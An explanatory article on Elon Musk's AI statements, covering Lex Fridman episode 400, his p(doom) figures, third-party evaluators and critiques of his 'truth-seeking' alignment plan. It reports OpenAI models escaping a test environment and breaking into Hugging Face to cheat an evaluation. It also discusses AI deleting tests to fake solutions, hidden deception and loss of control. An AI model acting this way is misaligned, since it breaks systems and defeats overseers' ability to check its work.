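# Elon Musk on AI catastrophe, truth-seeking AI and AGI dates: Lex Fridman Podcast #400 and the statements around it

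## What Musk said about AI in the episode

Episode 400 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 9 November 2023, is a conversation of a little over two hours between Elon Musk and Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts long interviews. It was Musk's fourth appearance on the show. The episode's page, *#400*, lists Musk as chief executive of X, xAI, SpaceX, Tesla, Neuralink and The Boring Company. The newest of these was xAI, now part of SpaceX, which Musk launched in July 2023 after months of warning about AI's potential for "civilisation destruction", as TechCentral reported at the time. Its chatbot, Grok, was only days old when they talked, and Fridman put questions to it during the interview.

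People often link the episode with three claims of Musk's. One is a number for p(doom), shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Another is a near date for AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow. People also credit the episode with Musk's answer to the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. His answer is to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, whose main aim is to find out what is true about the universe. In July 2023 he also spoke of a "maximally curious" AI, which he expects to value humanity because humanity is interesting. (A standing objection is the Waluigi problem, the worry that training an AI towards one set of values also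 makes the opposite set easy to bring out.)

The Lex Fridman Podcast's full transcript of the episode, *Transcript for Elon Musk*, contains no probability of AI catastrophe, no date for AGI and no use of the phrase "truth-seeking". Musk gave the probabilities and dates, and used the phrase, on other occasions between 2023 and 2026.

Two remarks could pass for such odds if someone clipped them. At 0:13 Fridman mentioned Musk's warnings about AGI and then asked whether he worried about nuclear war. Musk answered that its current probability was "quite low", though he might be wrong. At 0:46 he called the annihilation of all life on Earth "a certainty", but he was talking about the Sun, which will slowly expand and boil the oceans, perhaps in half a billion years, and about what follows if life never leaves the planet. (Timestamps here follow the transcript; those on the episode's page run about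 ten minutes later.)

Fridman asked one direct question about AI and a bad future. At 1:04, he asked whether Musk worried that AI could enable a dystopia like *1984* or *Brave New World*. Musk replied that a real drug has the same name as the one in Huxley's novel. They then asked Grok about the drug, and Musk did not answer the question.

### Grok, physics and error

The main discussion of AI begins at 0:34. Musk said xAI had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel in which a computer works out the answer to life, the universe and everything, but nobody knows what the question was. He used the joke to argue that, although we do not know the meaning of life, more consciousness, "digital and biological", would help us work out what to ask. He called this "a philosophy of curiosity" (0:35). This is the closest the episode comes to the safety argument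 of July 2023, but Musk did not add the claim that would make it a safety argument, that a curious AI would protect people or find them worth keeping.

Musk's comments about truth concerned reliability. He complained at 0:36 that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, invent things most often on important, difficult questions. xAI wanted answers that a user could trace back to physics and mathematical logic, and it aimed to be "as truthful as possible about the answers with acknowledged error" (0:37). Musk accepted that some error would always remain, so he wanted to minimise how often the system is "confidently wrong".

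That aim mixes accuracy and honesty. A system is accurate if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true. A system that repeats a falsehood it learned as true in training is therefore honest but wrong. "Acknowledged error" mostly concerns honesty about confidence, which statisticians would call calibration. About 90 per cent of the answers a calibrated system gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right.

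Musk had a different test for accuracy. He said at 0:38 that an AI that cannot figure out new physics is "clearly not equal to humans", because humans have done it. This criterion for human-level AI has no date attached, and it is demanding, since very few humans have found new physics. Two minutes later he treated physics as the standard for everything else, saying that one must test any conclusion "against the ground truth of reality". Fridman suggested that a model which matches physics would also deserve more trust about politics. Musk did not pursue the idea. The inference is weak because experiments can expose a wrong claim in mechanics, but there is no experiment to run for many political disputes.

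At 1:47 Fridman asked Grok what Musk had been wrong about. Musk objected that the answer implied he did not really have "funding secured" when he tweeted about taking Tesla private, and that it reported a settlement in a defamation case he said he had won in court. He blamed "conventional media" in the training data and proposed adding the actual court decisions (1:53). Court records are certainly a better source for what a jury decided. But a verdict that clears Musk of liability over the tweet does not by itself establish that the funding was secured, and physics cannot settle the question either. Somebody has to choose which sources the model learns from, and here the proposal came from Musk, who owned the company and was the subject of the answer.

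At 0:40, Musk said that predicting token after token is like adding up vectors, in that small errors accumulate and, many tokens later, the text "doesn't make any sense". In a simple model of this, each token has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back. The chance of still being on course after 1,000 tokens is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000 tokens, it is under 1 per cent.

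The argument assumes that nothing corrects the text once it goes wrong, and Musk addressed that assumption directly. He thought a model must do something similar to writers, who finish a draft, look at it as a whole and rewrite it until the beginning, middle and end agree. Fridman wondered whether reasoning is simply this kind of revision (0:41). The industry did move in that direction. Fortune (2025) traced xAI's own path from Grok 2, which predicted the next token, to Grok 4, which focused on "reasoning computation". Musk was right that uncorrected errors were the problem, but correcting them did not require abandoning token-by-token prediction. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, and they can catch mistakes in the working they write out before they answer.

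### A referee for AI companies

At 1:16 Fridman asked how Musk could use his work at xAI and Tesla to keep the development of AGI from becoming a competitive race. Musk said little about his own companies' part in the race. He said he had pushed for oversight for a long time and had been "somewhat of a Cassandra" for over a decade. He proposed "at least an objective third party who can be like a referee", who would go into the leading companies and understand what they were doing with AI. The referee might have no enforcement power, but could "at least voice concerns publicly".

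Musk gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and then spoke openly about the dangers of AI. Hinton is no longer at Google, Musk said, "so who's going to voice the concerns?" Employees know what is going on inside a company but aren't free to talk about it, and once they leave and can talk, their knowledge goes out of date. Musk's referee would have current knowledge and be free to publish it.

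This request is modest compared with the open letter Musk signed in March 2023, which urged companies to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's latest model at the time, as Fortune (2023) reported. A referee without enforcement power can only warn, and it depends on customers, investors or legislators to act on the warning. Musk did not say who would appoint or pay the referee, or what would happen if a company refused to give it access.

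He spent more time on regulators he disliked. He said Tesla answers to over a hundred agencies and a wildlife agency was holding up a rocket launch. He also said SpaceX once had to catch a seal, strap it to a board and play it sonic booms through headphones, then repeat the test with another seal (1:21). He told the story for laughs, but it helps explain his proposal. He objected to officials who could stop things that, in his view, they barely understood, whereas the referee he proposed would understand AI but lack the power to stop it.

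### Open source and the founding of OpenAI

At 1:23 Fridman raised open source as another way to stop one company from dominating AGI. Musk first brought up computing power. Nobody can run AGI on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet", he said, and xAI had trained Grok on 8,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. He was "biased towards open sourcing", perhaps after a delay of about six months, but did not say what the delay was for. The obvious use would be to check a model for dangers before release, because nobody can recall it once others have copied it.

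He also asked what open-sourcing a model makes open (1:28). A trained model is a giant file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs it is short. Most of the software work goes into separating good data from bad, and the weights do not show how the company did that. Publishing them therefore lets people use and alter a model but gives them little insight into how it was made. The stakes of publishing weights have risen since 2023. By the summer of 2026, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download and modify its weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

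Musk then talked about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he had co-founded. This is his account, and Larry Page, the Google co-founder he criticized most, was not there to respond. Musk said he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him about AI safety, that Page "did not care" about it, at least then, and that Page once called him a "speciesist" for being pro-human. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind and employed, by Musk's guess, two thirds of the world's AI researchers. Musk wanted a counterweight and described himself as "the prime mover" behind OpenAI. He said his friendship with Page ended when he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google, after a long contest with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

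Musk also said he had provided all of OpenAI's early funding, over $40 million, and that the "open" in its name meant open source. He said it had since become "closed source for maximum profit", which he called "not good karma" (1:27). Musk owned a new competitor to OpenAI when he told this story, and he has since taken the dispute to court. His account is good evidence of how he sees his own motives, but weaker evidence of what Page believed, because it gives only one side of a private argument.

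### What became of the referee

In July 2026 the idea came back in two forms, and Musk supported both. One was a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release, proposed by Hassabis, who had once competed with Musk for Sutskever. Industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Axios noted that its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules. Musk publicly endorsed the plan, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

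Musk's own version, which he described in an interview with The Economist, gave the government a smaller role. Under the plan reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. Each would give its rivals a week or two of early access to a new model, and government would step in only if a company failed to work on a problem that another had flagged. Musk said that "competitors can keep each other honest", but doubted that officials without deep technical understanding could judge whether a model was fit for release.

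Rivals have the expertise to test each other's models, but they lack objectivity, the quality Musk put first when he asked for an *objective* third party in 2023. A competitor gains if a rival's launch slips, so its warnings are easy to dismiss. It also needs that rival's goodwill when its own model comes up for review, so it has a reason to keep quiet. And early access shows each company what the others are about to sell. Companies already cooperate in a more limited way through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members share information about threats but not unreleased models. xAI was not a member when Musk spoke. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, the former US communications regulator Wheeler made the wider case against leaving AI safety to the companies. By mid-September, Musk was again calling for rivals to test each other's models, Abdullahi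 (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*.

Anthropic, another leading developer, was developing something much closer to the referee of 2023. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks and badges at the company and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced support within hours, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports.

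METR has no enforcement power, but it has published findings that AI companies' own accounts left out. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. In November METR assessed Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

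The November assessment also showed a weakness in outside evaluation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the company had kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings when it gave the six employees access. Evaluators whose only power is publicity lose some of it when the company they are assessing can redact their findings. Critics also question the neutrality of some existing evaluators because of their close ties to the effective altruism movement, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the terms fell short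 of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Musk's own company has moved more slowly. SpaceX testified on AI safety before the New York City Council in October 2026, but only after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena (CBS News, *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*). The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, called the testimony "simply unacceptable" (BKReader, *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*). In September, SpaceX did join Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external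 auditor*).

xAI has a promise and a deadline to meet. As of early December, there was no public sign of an outside team inside the company comparable to METR's at Anthropic. An auditor might not fill that role anyway. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments Stan lists requires a company to let its auditor publish anything, which was the one power Musk gave his referee in 2023.

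## Musk's estimates of the chance of catastrophe

Musk warned about AI for years before he estimated the chance of catastrophe. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). On 31 October 2023, nine days before the Fridman episode came out, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that digital superintelligence "seems like it could be dangerous" (Chinook Observer, *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*). At the UK's AI Safety Summit that week, he said only that the chance of AI going bad was "not zero", and he gave no figure in the Fridman episode.

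The range people now quote dates from March 2024, when Musk said at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that there was "some chance that [AI] will end humanity" and put that chance at 10 to 20 per cent. He did not explain his reasoning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*, which took the figure from Business Insider. He has since given the same range, or one end of it, several times.

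| Date | Occasion | Musk's estimate | The bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Meeting of US governors | No number | "Greatest risk we face as a civilization" |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Summit | "Not zero" | AI going bad |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10 to 20% | AI "will end humanity" |
| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | 10 to 20% | "It goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | "Annihilation" |
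| By early 2026 | Ted Cruz's podcast | 10 to 20%, in "5 to 10 years" | AI wiping out humanity |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | "Not zero" | Risk from AI and robots |
| September 2026 | Post on X | About 10%, agreeing with someone else's figure | Human extinction |
| September 2026 | All-In Summit | No number; "very significant" | "The danger of AI" |

The Riyadh remark is the mildest of Musk's numerical estimates. He said there that AI was "most likely going to be great", according to Fortune (2024), and the risk he described was of AI going bad, which could happen without killing everyone. On Rogan's podcast he spoke of annihilation, but he offered the figure, "only a 20% chance", as reassurance.

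A 2017 remark often attributed to Musk puts the chance of making AI safe at 5 to 10 per cent. That implies a 90 to 95 per cent chance of unsafe AI, which is not a p(doom), because unsafe AI need not cause extinction. His later estimates of p(doom) are all far lower, but the difference does not show that he has become more optimistic.

### What he said in 2026

In July Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, reminded Musk of his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and asked whether he had changed his view, since he now seemed relaxed. He replied that the risk was "not zero", but that he had decided to "look on the bright side", according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When she asked again whether the figure still stood, Musk said that in the long run we are all dead and the universe will probably end in heat death, so "it really is all about the journey".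 According to the website's summary, he kept to 10 to 20 per cent, but in the transcript only Minton Beddoes gives the number.

The heat death of the universe has no bearing on whether to accept a large risk this decade, because the same reasoning would make seat belts unnecessary. Minton Beddoes then asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of blowing up. He replied, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," and it is unclear whether he meant that he would board.

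"Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," he told her. He had expressed a similar feeling in September 2018, when he told Rogan that he had taken on a "fatalist attitude" to AI (TimesLIVE, *Don't blame the dagga*, 2018). At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity and that, if not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). He also told The Economist that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. The magazine's article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, pointed out that optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since he is building both the AI and the robots.

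By September he sounded worried again. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk first called this a "psy op", then said he had long warned about AI himself and more or less agreed on X that it has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. On 14 September he appeared at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles with SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell. His remarks on AI risk start about 27 minutes into the recording, according to a forum user's summary, *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026). He said the danger was now "very significant", and that when people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

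He also mocked them, saying it was absurd to give a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like (The Paper [澎湃新闻], *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. The same criticism applies to Musk, because SpaceX had already listed its shares before the July interview, and xAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $40 billion when he gave the 10 to 20 per cent estimate in Riyadh.

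### What the percentage refers to

"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization, or humanity losing control of its future, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Musk's p(doom) depends heavily on which meaning is used. In the July interview he said humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, because the gap in intelligence between AI and humans would be greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If loss of control counts as doom, his p(doom) is well over 50 per cent. But in most of the futures he calls good, humans are no longer in charge, so his 10 to 20 per cent makes sense only as the chance that AI both takes over and things go badly for people.

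An estimate of the chance of catastrophe also needs a time period, and Musk has given one only in his interview with Ted Cruz, a Republican senator. According to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Musk said on the podcast that annihilation might come in the next "5 to 10 years", and Cruz recalled the exchange on television in September. Musk's other estimates could cover a decade or all of future history.

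Musk has also not said whether his estimate assumes that someone builds AGI. If superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the period, and a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if it does, the overall risk from it is 10 per cent. Both ends of Musk's range could therefore come from the same belief about how dangerous the technology is. The distinction matters less for Musk than for most people because he expects superintelligence within years, which makes the two figures nearly equal.

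Musk has never shown how he arrived at his estimate. He has not published a model or a list of the ways things could go wrong with a probability for each. In 2024 he said he roughly agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is also 10 to 20 per cent, so the two figures should not count as independent evidence. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". His guess still has some value because it draws on decades of work with neural networks, but it is too rough to support fine distinctions, such as whether the risk fell between Musk's 20 per cent in February 2025 and his 10 per cent in September 2026.

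### Other people's estimates

Musk's range is typical of those who give numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent covers three decades, as Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

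If the risk is the same every year, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe over thirty years is about 0.7 per cent a year, compared with about 2.2 per cent a year over ten years and 4.4 per cent over five. So if Musk meant what he told Cruz, he thought the yearly risk was three to six times as high as Hinton did, even though he said they roughly agreed. He more likely repeated Hinton's number without the period it covered.

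Some people in the field put the risk far outside this range. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, has put it at 99.99 per cent and higher, and called Musk's estimate "too conservative". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Others who take the risk seriously decline to give a number. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that the risk is "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board in September, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano also stated a condition, which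 Musk has never done. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano said, they should expect to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". From this condition, unlike a bare percentage, a listener can learn what would have to change for the danger to fall.

### Does the good outcome outweigh the bad?

In 2024 Musk argued for going ahead with AI development because "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". He told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because, he said, the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone.

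The most likely outcome is not enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, the player has a 17 per cent chance of dying, which is inside Musk's range, but will most likely survive. Whether to play depends on the prize and on how much worse death is than not playing.

Let p be the chance that advanced AI goes badly, L the loss if it does, and G the gain if it goes well, both measured against never building it. Building it has a higher expected value than not building it only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. At p = 0.2, the top of Musk's range, L must be less than 4G, and at p = 0.1 it must be less than 9G. Amodei's 25 per cent would lower the limit to 3G, and at Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent G would have to be about 10,000 times L.

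Musk has never said how large he thinks L and G are, and their sizes depend heavily on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may well find that extinction fails the test. Most people would refuse a one-in-five chance of death for themselves and their children, however rich they became if they survived, because extra wealth is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty.

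Building AI passes this test more easily if one considers the very long run, as Musk often does. Suppose extinction would destroy a future of value V, and successful AI would increase that value by a fraction k. Then L is V and G is kV, and at p = 0.2 building AI has the higher expected value whenever k is above a quarter. Anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases and spread life to other planets will think k is far larger than that. On those assumptions, Musk is right that building AI is better than never building it.

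Even then, the calculation leaves out consent. Axios compared the warnings to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Those passengers could get off the plane, but a few AI companies are taking this risk on behalf of everyone. A large expected gain does not by itself give them the right to do that.

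### Building later, and the momentum reply

Building AI now is also easiest to justify when the alternative is never building it, but few of the people who want to slow down propose that. In his September essay, Amodei asked developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could evaluate each model properly before the next, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). So the relevant comparison is between building AI now and building it later at a lower risk.

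If waiting would cut the risk from p to q, but also reduce the gain G by c because the benefits arrive late, then waiting is better than building now when (p − q)(G + L) is greater than (1 − q)c. For example, if p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and the loss L is twice the gain, building now is worth 0.8G − 0.4G, or 0.4G, which is better than never building. Waiting is worth 0.7G before subtracting the effect of the delay, and is better than building now if the delay reduces the gain by less than a third. Musk's argument can therefore rule out a permanent ban without ruling out a pause of a few years.

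People disagree about how harmful a delay would be. If the benefits of AI would last for centuries, losing a few years of them is a tiny fraction of G, but someone with a fatal illness that AI might soon cure could die waiting for it. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. If q equals p, a delay postpones the benefits without reducing the risk.

Musk answers that nobody can choose to wait. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told The Economist. He gave the founding of OpenAI as evidence, saying that Anthropic later split off from it and that the result was faster progress, which "wasn't really my intention". He said he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

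If AI is coming whatever Musk does, as this reply assumes, then what he should do depends on whether his taking part makes the risk larger or smaller, and no longer on the size of G and L. Yampolskiy raised this objection in 2024, saying it was no use trying to beat competitors to it because "uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad", whoever builds it. Musk's own account of OpenAI supports the objection, because in it an attempt to reduce the danger by taking part ended up speeding up the race.

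Even if no single company can stop AI, the leading companies might be able to slow it together. Musk and Altman backed Amodei's essay less than two months after Musk told The Economist that he saw no way to stop the momentum. But The Paper reported that Musk later said he endorsed Amodei's view of the danger, not the whole plan for slowing down. Legum, writing a few days after the essay, saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. Chinese developers, whose cheaper models were catching up, had not promised to slow down.

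Musk may be right about the momentum. That would excuse him for failing to stop the race, but it would not justify entering it with another company. To justify that, he needs a reason to think xAI's models will be safer than the ones its rivals would have built anyway. The reason he gives is that xAI's models will be truth-seeking.

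## Truth-seeking as a way to make AI safe

Musk made the argument in audio events on Twitter in July 2023. The main one introduced xAI's founding team, and the forum post *Elon Musk Announces xAI* dates it to 14 July. He said there that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. Its purpose would be to understand the universe. Musk argued that such an AI would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, and would therefore want humanity to continue. He considered even Mars, which he hopes to settle, much duller than an Earth with people on it.

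Musk preferred this goal because he distrusted the usual one of programming morality into an AI. A company that does so has to decide whose morality to use. It also runs into the Waluigi problem, in which a model that has learned what good behaviour looks like has also learned its reverse and can flip into it. The problem is named after a Nintendo character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. Musk thought a commitment to physical truth avoided this problem because there is no "not physics" for the model to flip into.

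The argument has another premise, which Musk stated most clearly in February 2026 when he called it "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over machines with a million times more intelligence than all humans. If he is right, people's safety will depend on the machines' goals.

Musk has kept the plan and added to it. When he returned to Fridman's podcast in August 2024, for episode 438, he warned against training an AI away from the truth and restated his "religion of curiosity", according to the website MuskWiki. In January 2026 he named beauty alongside truth and curiosity. Adding beauty raises again the question he had wanted to avoid, because somebody has to decide whose taste the AI should have. By July 2026 he was also using truth-seeking as a selling point, calling the new Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop*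 (2026).

"Truth-seeking" covers curiosity, accuracy and honesty, and it is possible to have some of these without the others. A good spy, for example, is curious and accurate but lies to people. Musk's claim that an AI would keep people because they are interesting depends on the AI being curious, not honest. His proposal to test an AI's answers against physics would measure accuracy. His warning about teaching an AI to lie concerns honesty, which matters because an honest AI would tell people about a dangerous plan while they could still stop it.

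### Would a curious AI keep people?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles and then run simulations that need few resources. Or it might study flourishing humans for a while, learn what it could and move on.

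All these outcomes are compatible with Musk's premise that humanity is more interesting than rocks. His conclusion also requires the much stronger assumptions that people will stay interesting indefinitely and that letting them live freely is the best way to study them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, put the point in terms of resources. In "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that happy, healthy, free humans are not a very efficient means of producing truths. The land, energy and matter that keep eight billion people comfortable could instead run many telescopes and computers. This objection is strongest against an AI that cares about truth above everything else. An AI that also cared about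 people could accept some inefficiency, but then that care, not truth-seeking, would protect them, and Musk's plan was supposed to work without programming it in.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this with Musk in a February 2026 interview, *Elon Musk*. He said that people may be more interesting than rocks, but not more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, which would all be much alike, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned from watching humanity develop.

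This is a good reply if the AI already has a galaxy to work with. Suppose that what it learns grows with the logarithm of the resources it uses, so that each doubling adds the same amount. By sparing people, it then gives up about 700 million times as much learning when they occupy half of its available resources as when they occupy a billionth. An AI confined to Earth is much closer to the first case, and it would have to get through that period before it reached the second. The reply also depends on the information disappearing with the people. If the AI could scan everyone first, or keep a few thousand people, it would lose far less by taking the rest of the planet.

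Patel also pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe and have not spread chimpanzees across it. Musk said that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had instead set up protected zones for them. But curiosity also led scientists to infect chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV, because the animals were so informative about human disease. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on them only in 2015, and concern for their welfare did much to get them out of laboratories.

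When Musk was asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for, he said Grok would care about expanding human civilization and that he would tell it, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness". The instruction is sensible, but it is also a moral value that Musk chooses and programs into an AI, which he would not need to do if curiosity were enough to protect people.

### Can anyone train an AI to be curious?

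Alexander doubted that developers could make curiosity an AI's goal, even if it were a safe one. Developers shape an AI by rewarding some actions and penalizing others, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions. An AI that explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune looks curious, but it might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system would then suit it best, because there would be nothing left to be wrong about. Or it might have learned to seek complexity. By the standard mathematical measures, random noise is more complex than a human being, so a powerful enough AI with that goal might replace people with noise.

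The noise problem has already appeared on a small scale in experiments. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) rewarded a program for reaching situations it failed to predict, which is one way to express curiosity as a formula. The program explored a maze well until the researchers added a television whose channel it could switch at random. Its progress through the maze then slowed sharply, because it could never predict the next picture. Better formulas can deal with this particular trap, but the researchers had to see it before they could fix it, which was safe because their program was weak.

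Curiosity that works as intended can also cause trouble. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem mainly to have wanted accurate information about their evaluation, and that wish gave them no reason to respect other people's computers.

Alexander shared Musk's unease about giving an AI one culture's morality, and thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it was not the whole alignment strategy. But he proposed working first on getting AIs to follow orders. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas he could not undo curiosity that was built in from the start. Musk would probably answer that a superintelligence will stop taking orders whatever anyone does. That is a reason to worry about the point when people lose control, but not a reason to make an irreversible choice of goal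 while they can still correct mistakes.

In the February interview, Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truthful once it was doing work that humans could not check. A model rewarded for solving problems can learn to fake solutions, for example by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier" and gave the example of a rocket, which blows up if its design is wrong. Patel answered that an AI can respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it has done.

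The key issue in that exchange is the difference between accuracy and honesty. A rocket that flies is evidence that the AI understood rockets, but not that its description of the rocket was complete, since an AI hiding something in the design would need to understand the physics just as well.

Patel also argued that being good at physics does not make someone's aims good, since physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics. Musk replied that such people were stuck in systems they could not escape, and that Nazi Germany had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for wanting only to go to the Moon. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, partly over remarks like that, but released him after about two weeks without a trial. Musk's reply conceded Patel's point, because if truth-seeking engineers will build weapons for whatever system they are in, their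 truth-seeking does not determine what they build.

Musk's technical proposal was to develop "debuggers" that look inside an AI and trace where a mistake or an attempt at deception came from. He praised Anthropic's work on this. Debuggers are a promising way to check honesty because they do not rely on the AI's own account, but they would be equally useful for an AI with a goal other than truth-seeking. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz's review of the interview, found Musk "more confused than ever about alignment". That judgment is too harsh on the debugger proposal, but it fits Musk's claim that physics will keep an AI honest.

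xAI's published training methods look much like those of other companies. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company has a language model judge how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and cuts the reward accordingly. The targets include deception, sabotage, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company also said that it measures deception and sycophancy because they "hypothetically might exacerbate loss of control risks". These are reasonable things to penalize. But a judge that scores behaviour as bad or worse is applying somebody's standards, which is what Musk criticized OpenAI for in 2023, and it can penalize only the deception it notices.

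### Lying and the Waluigi problem

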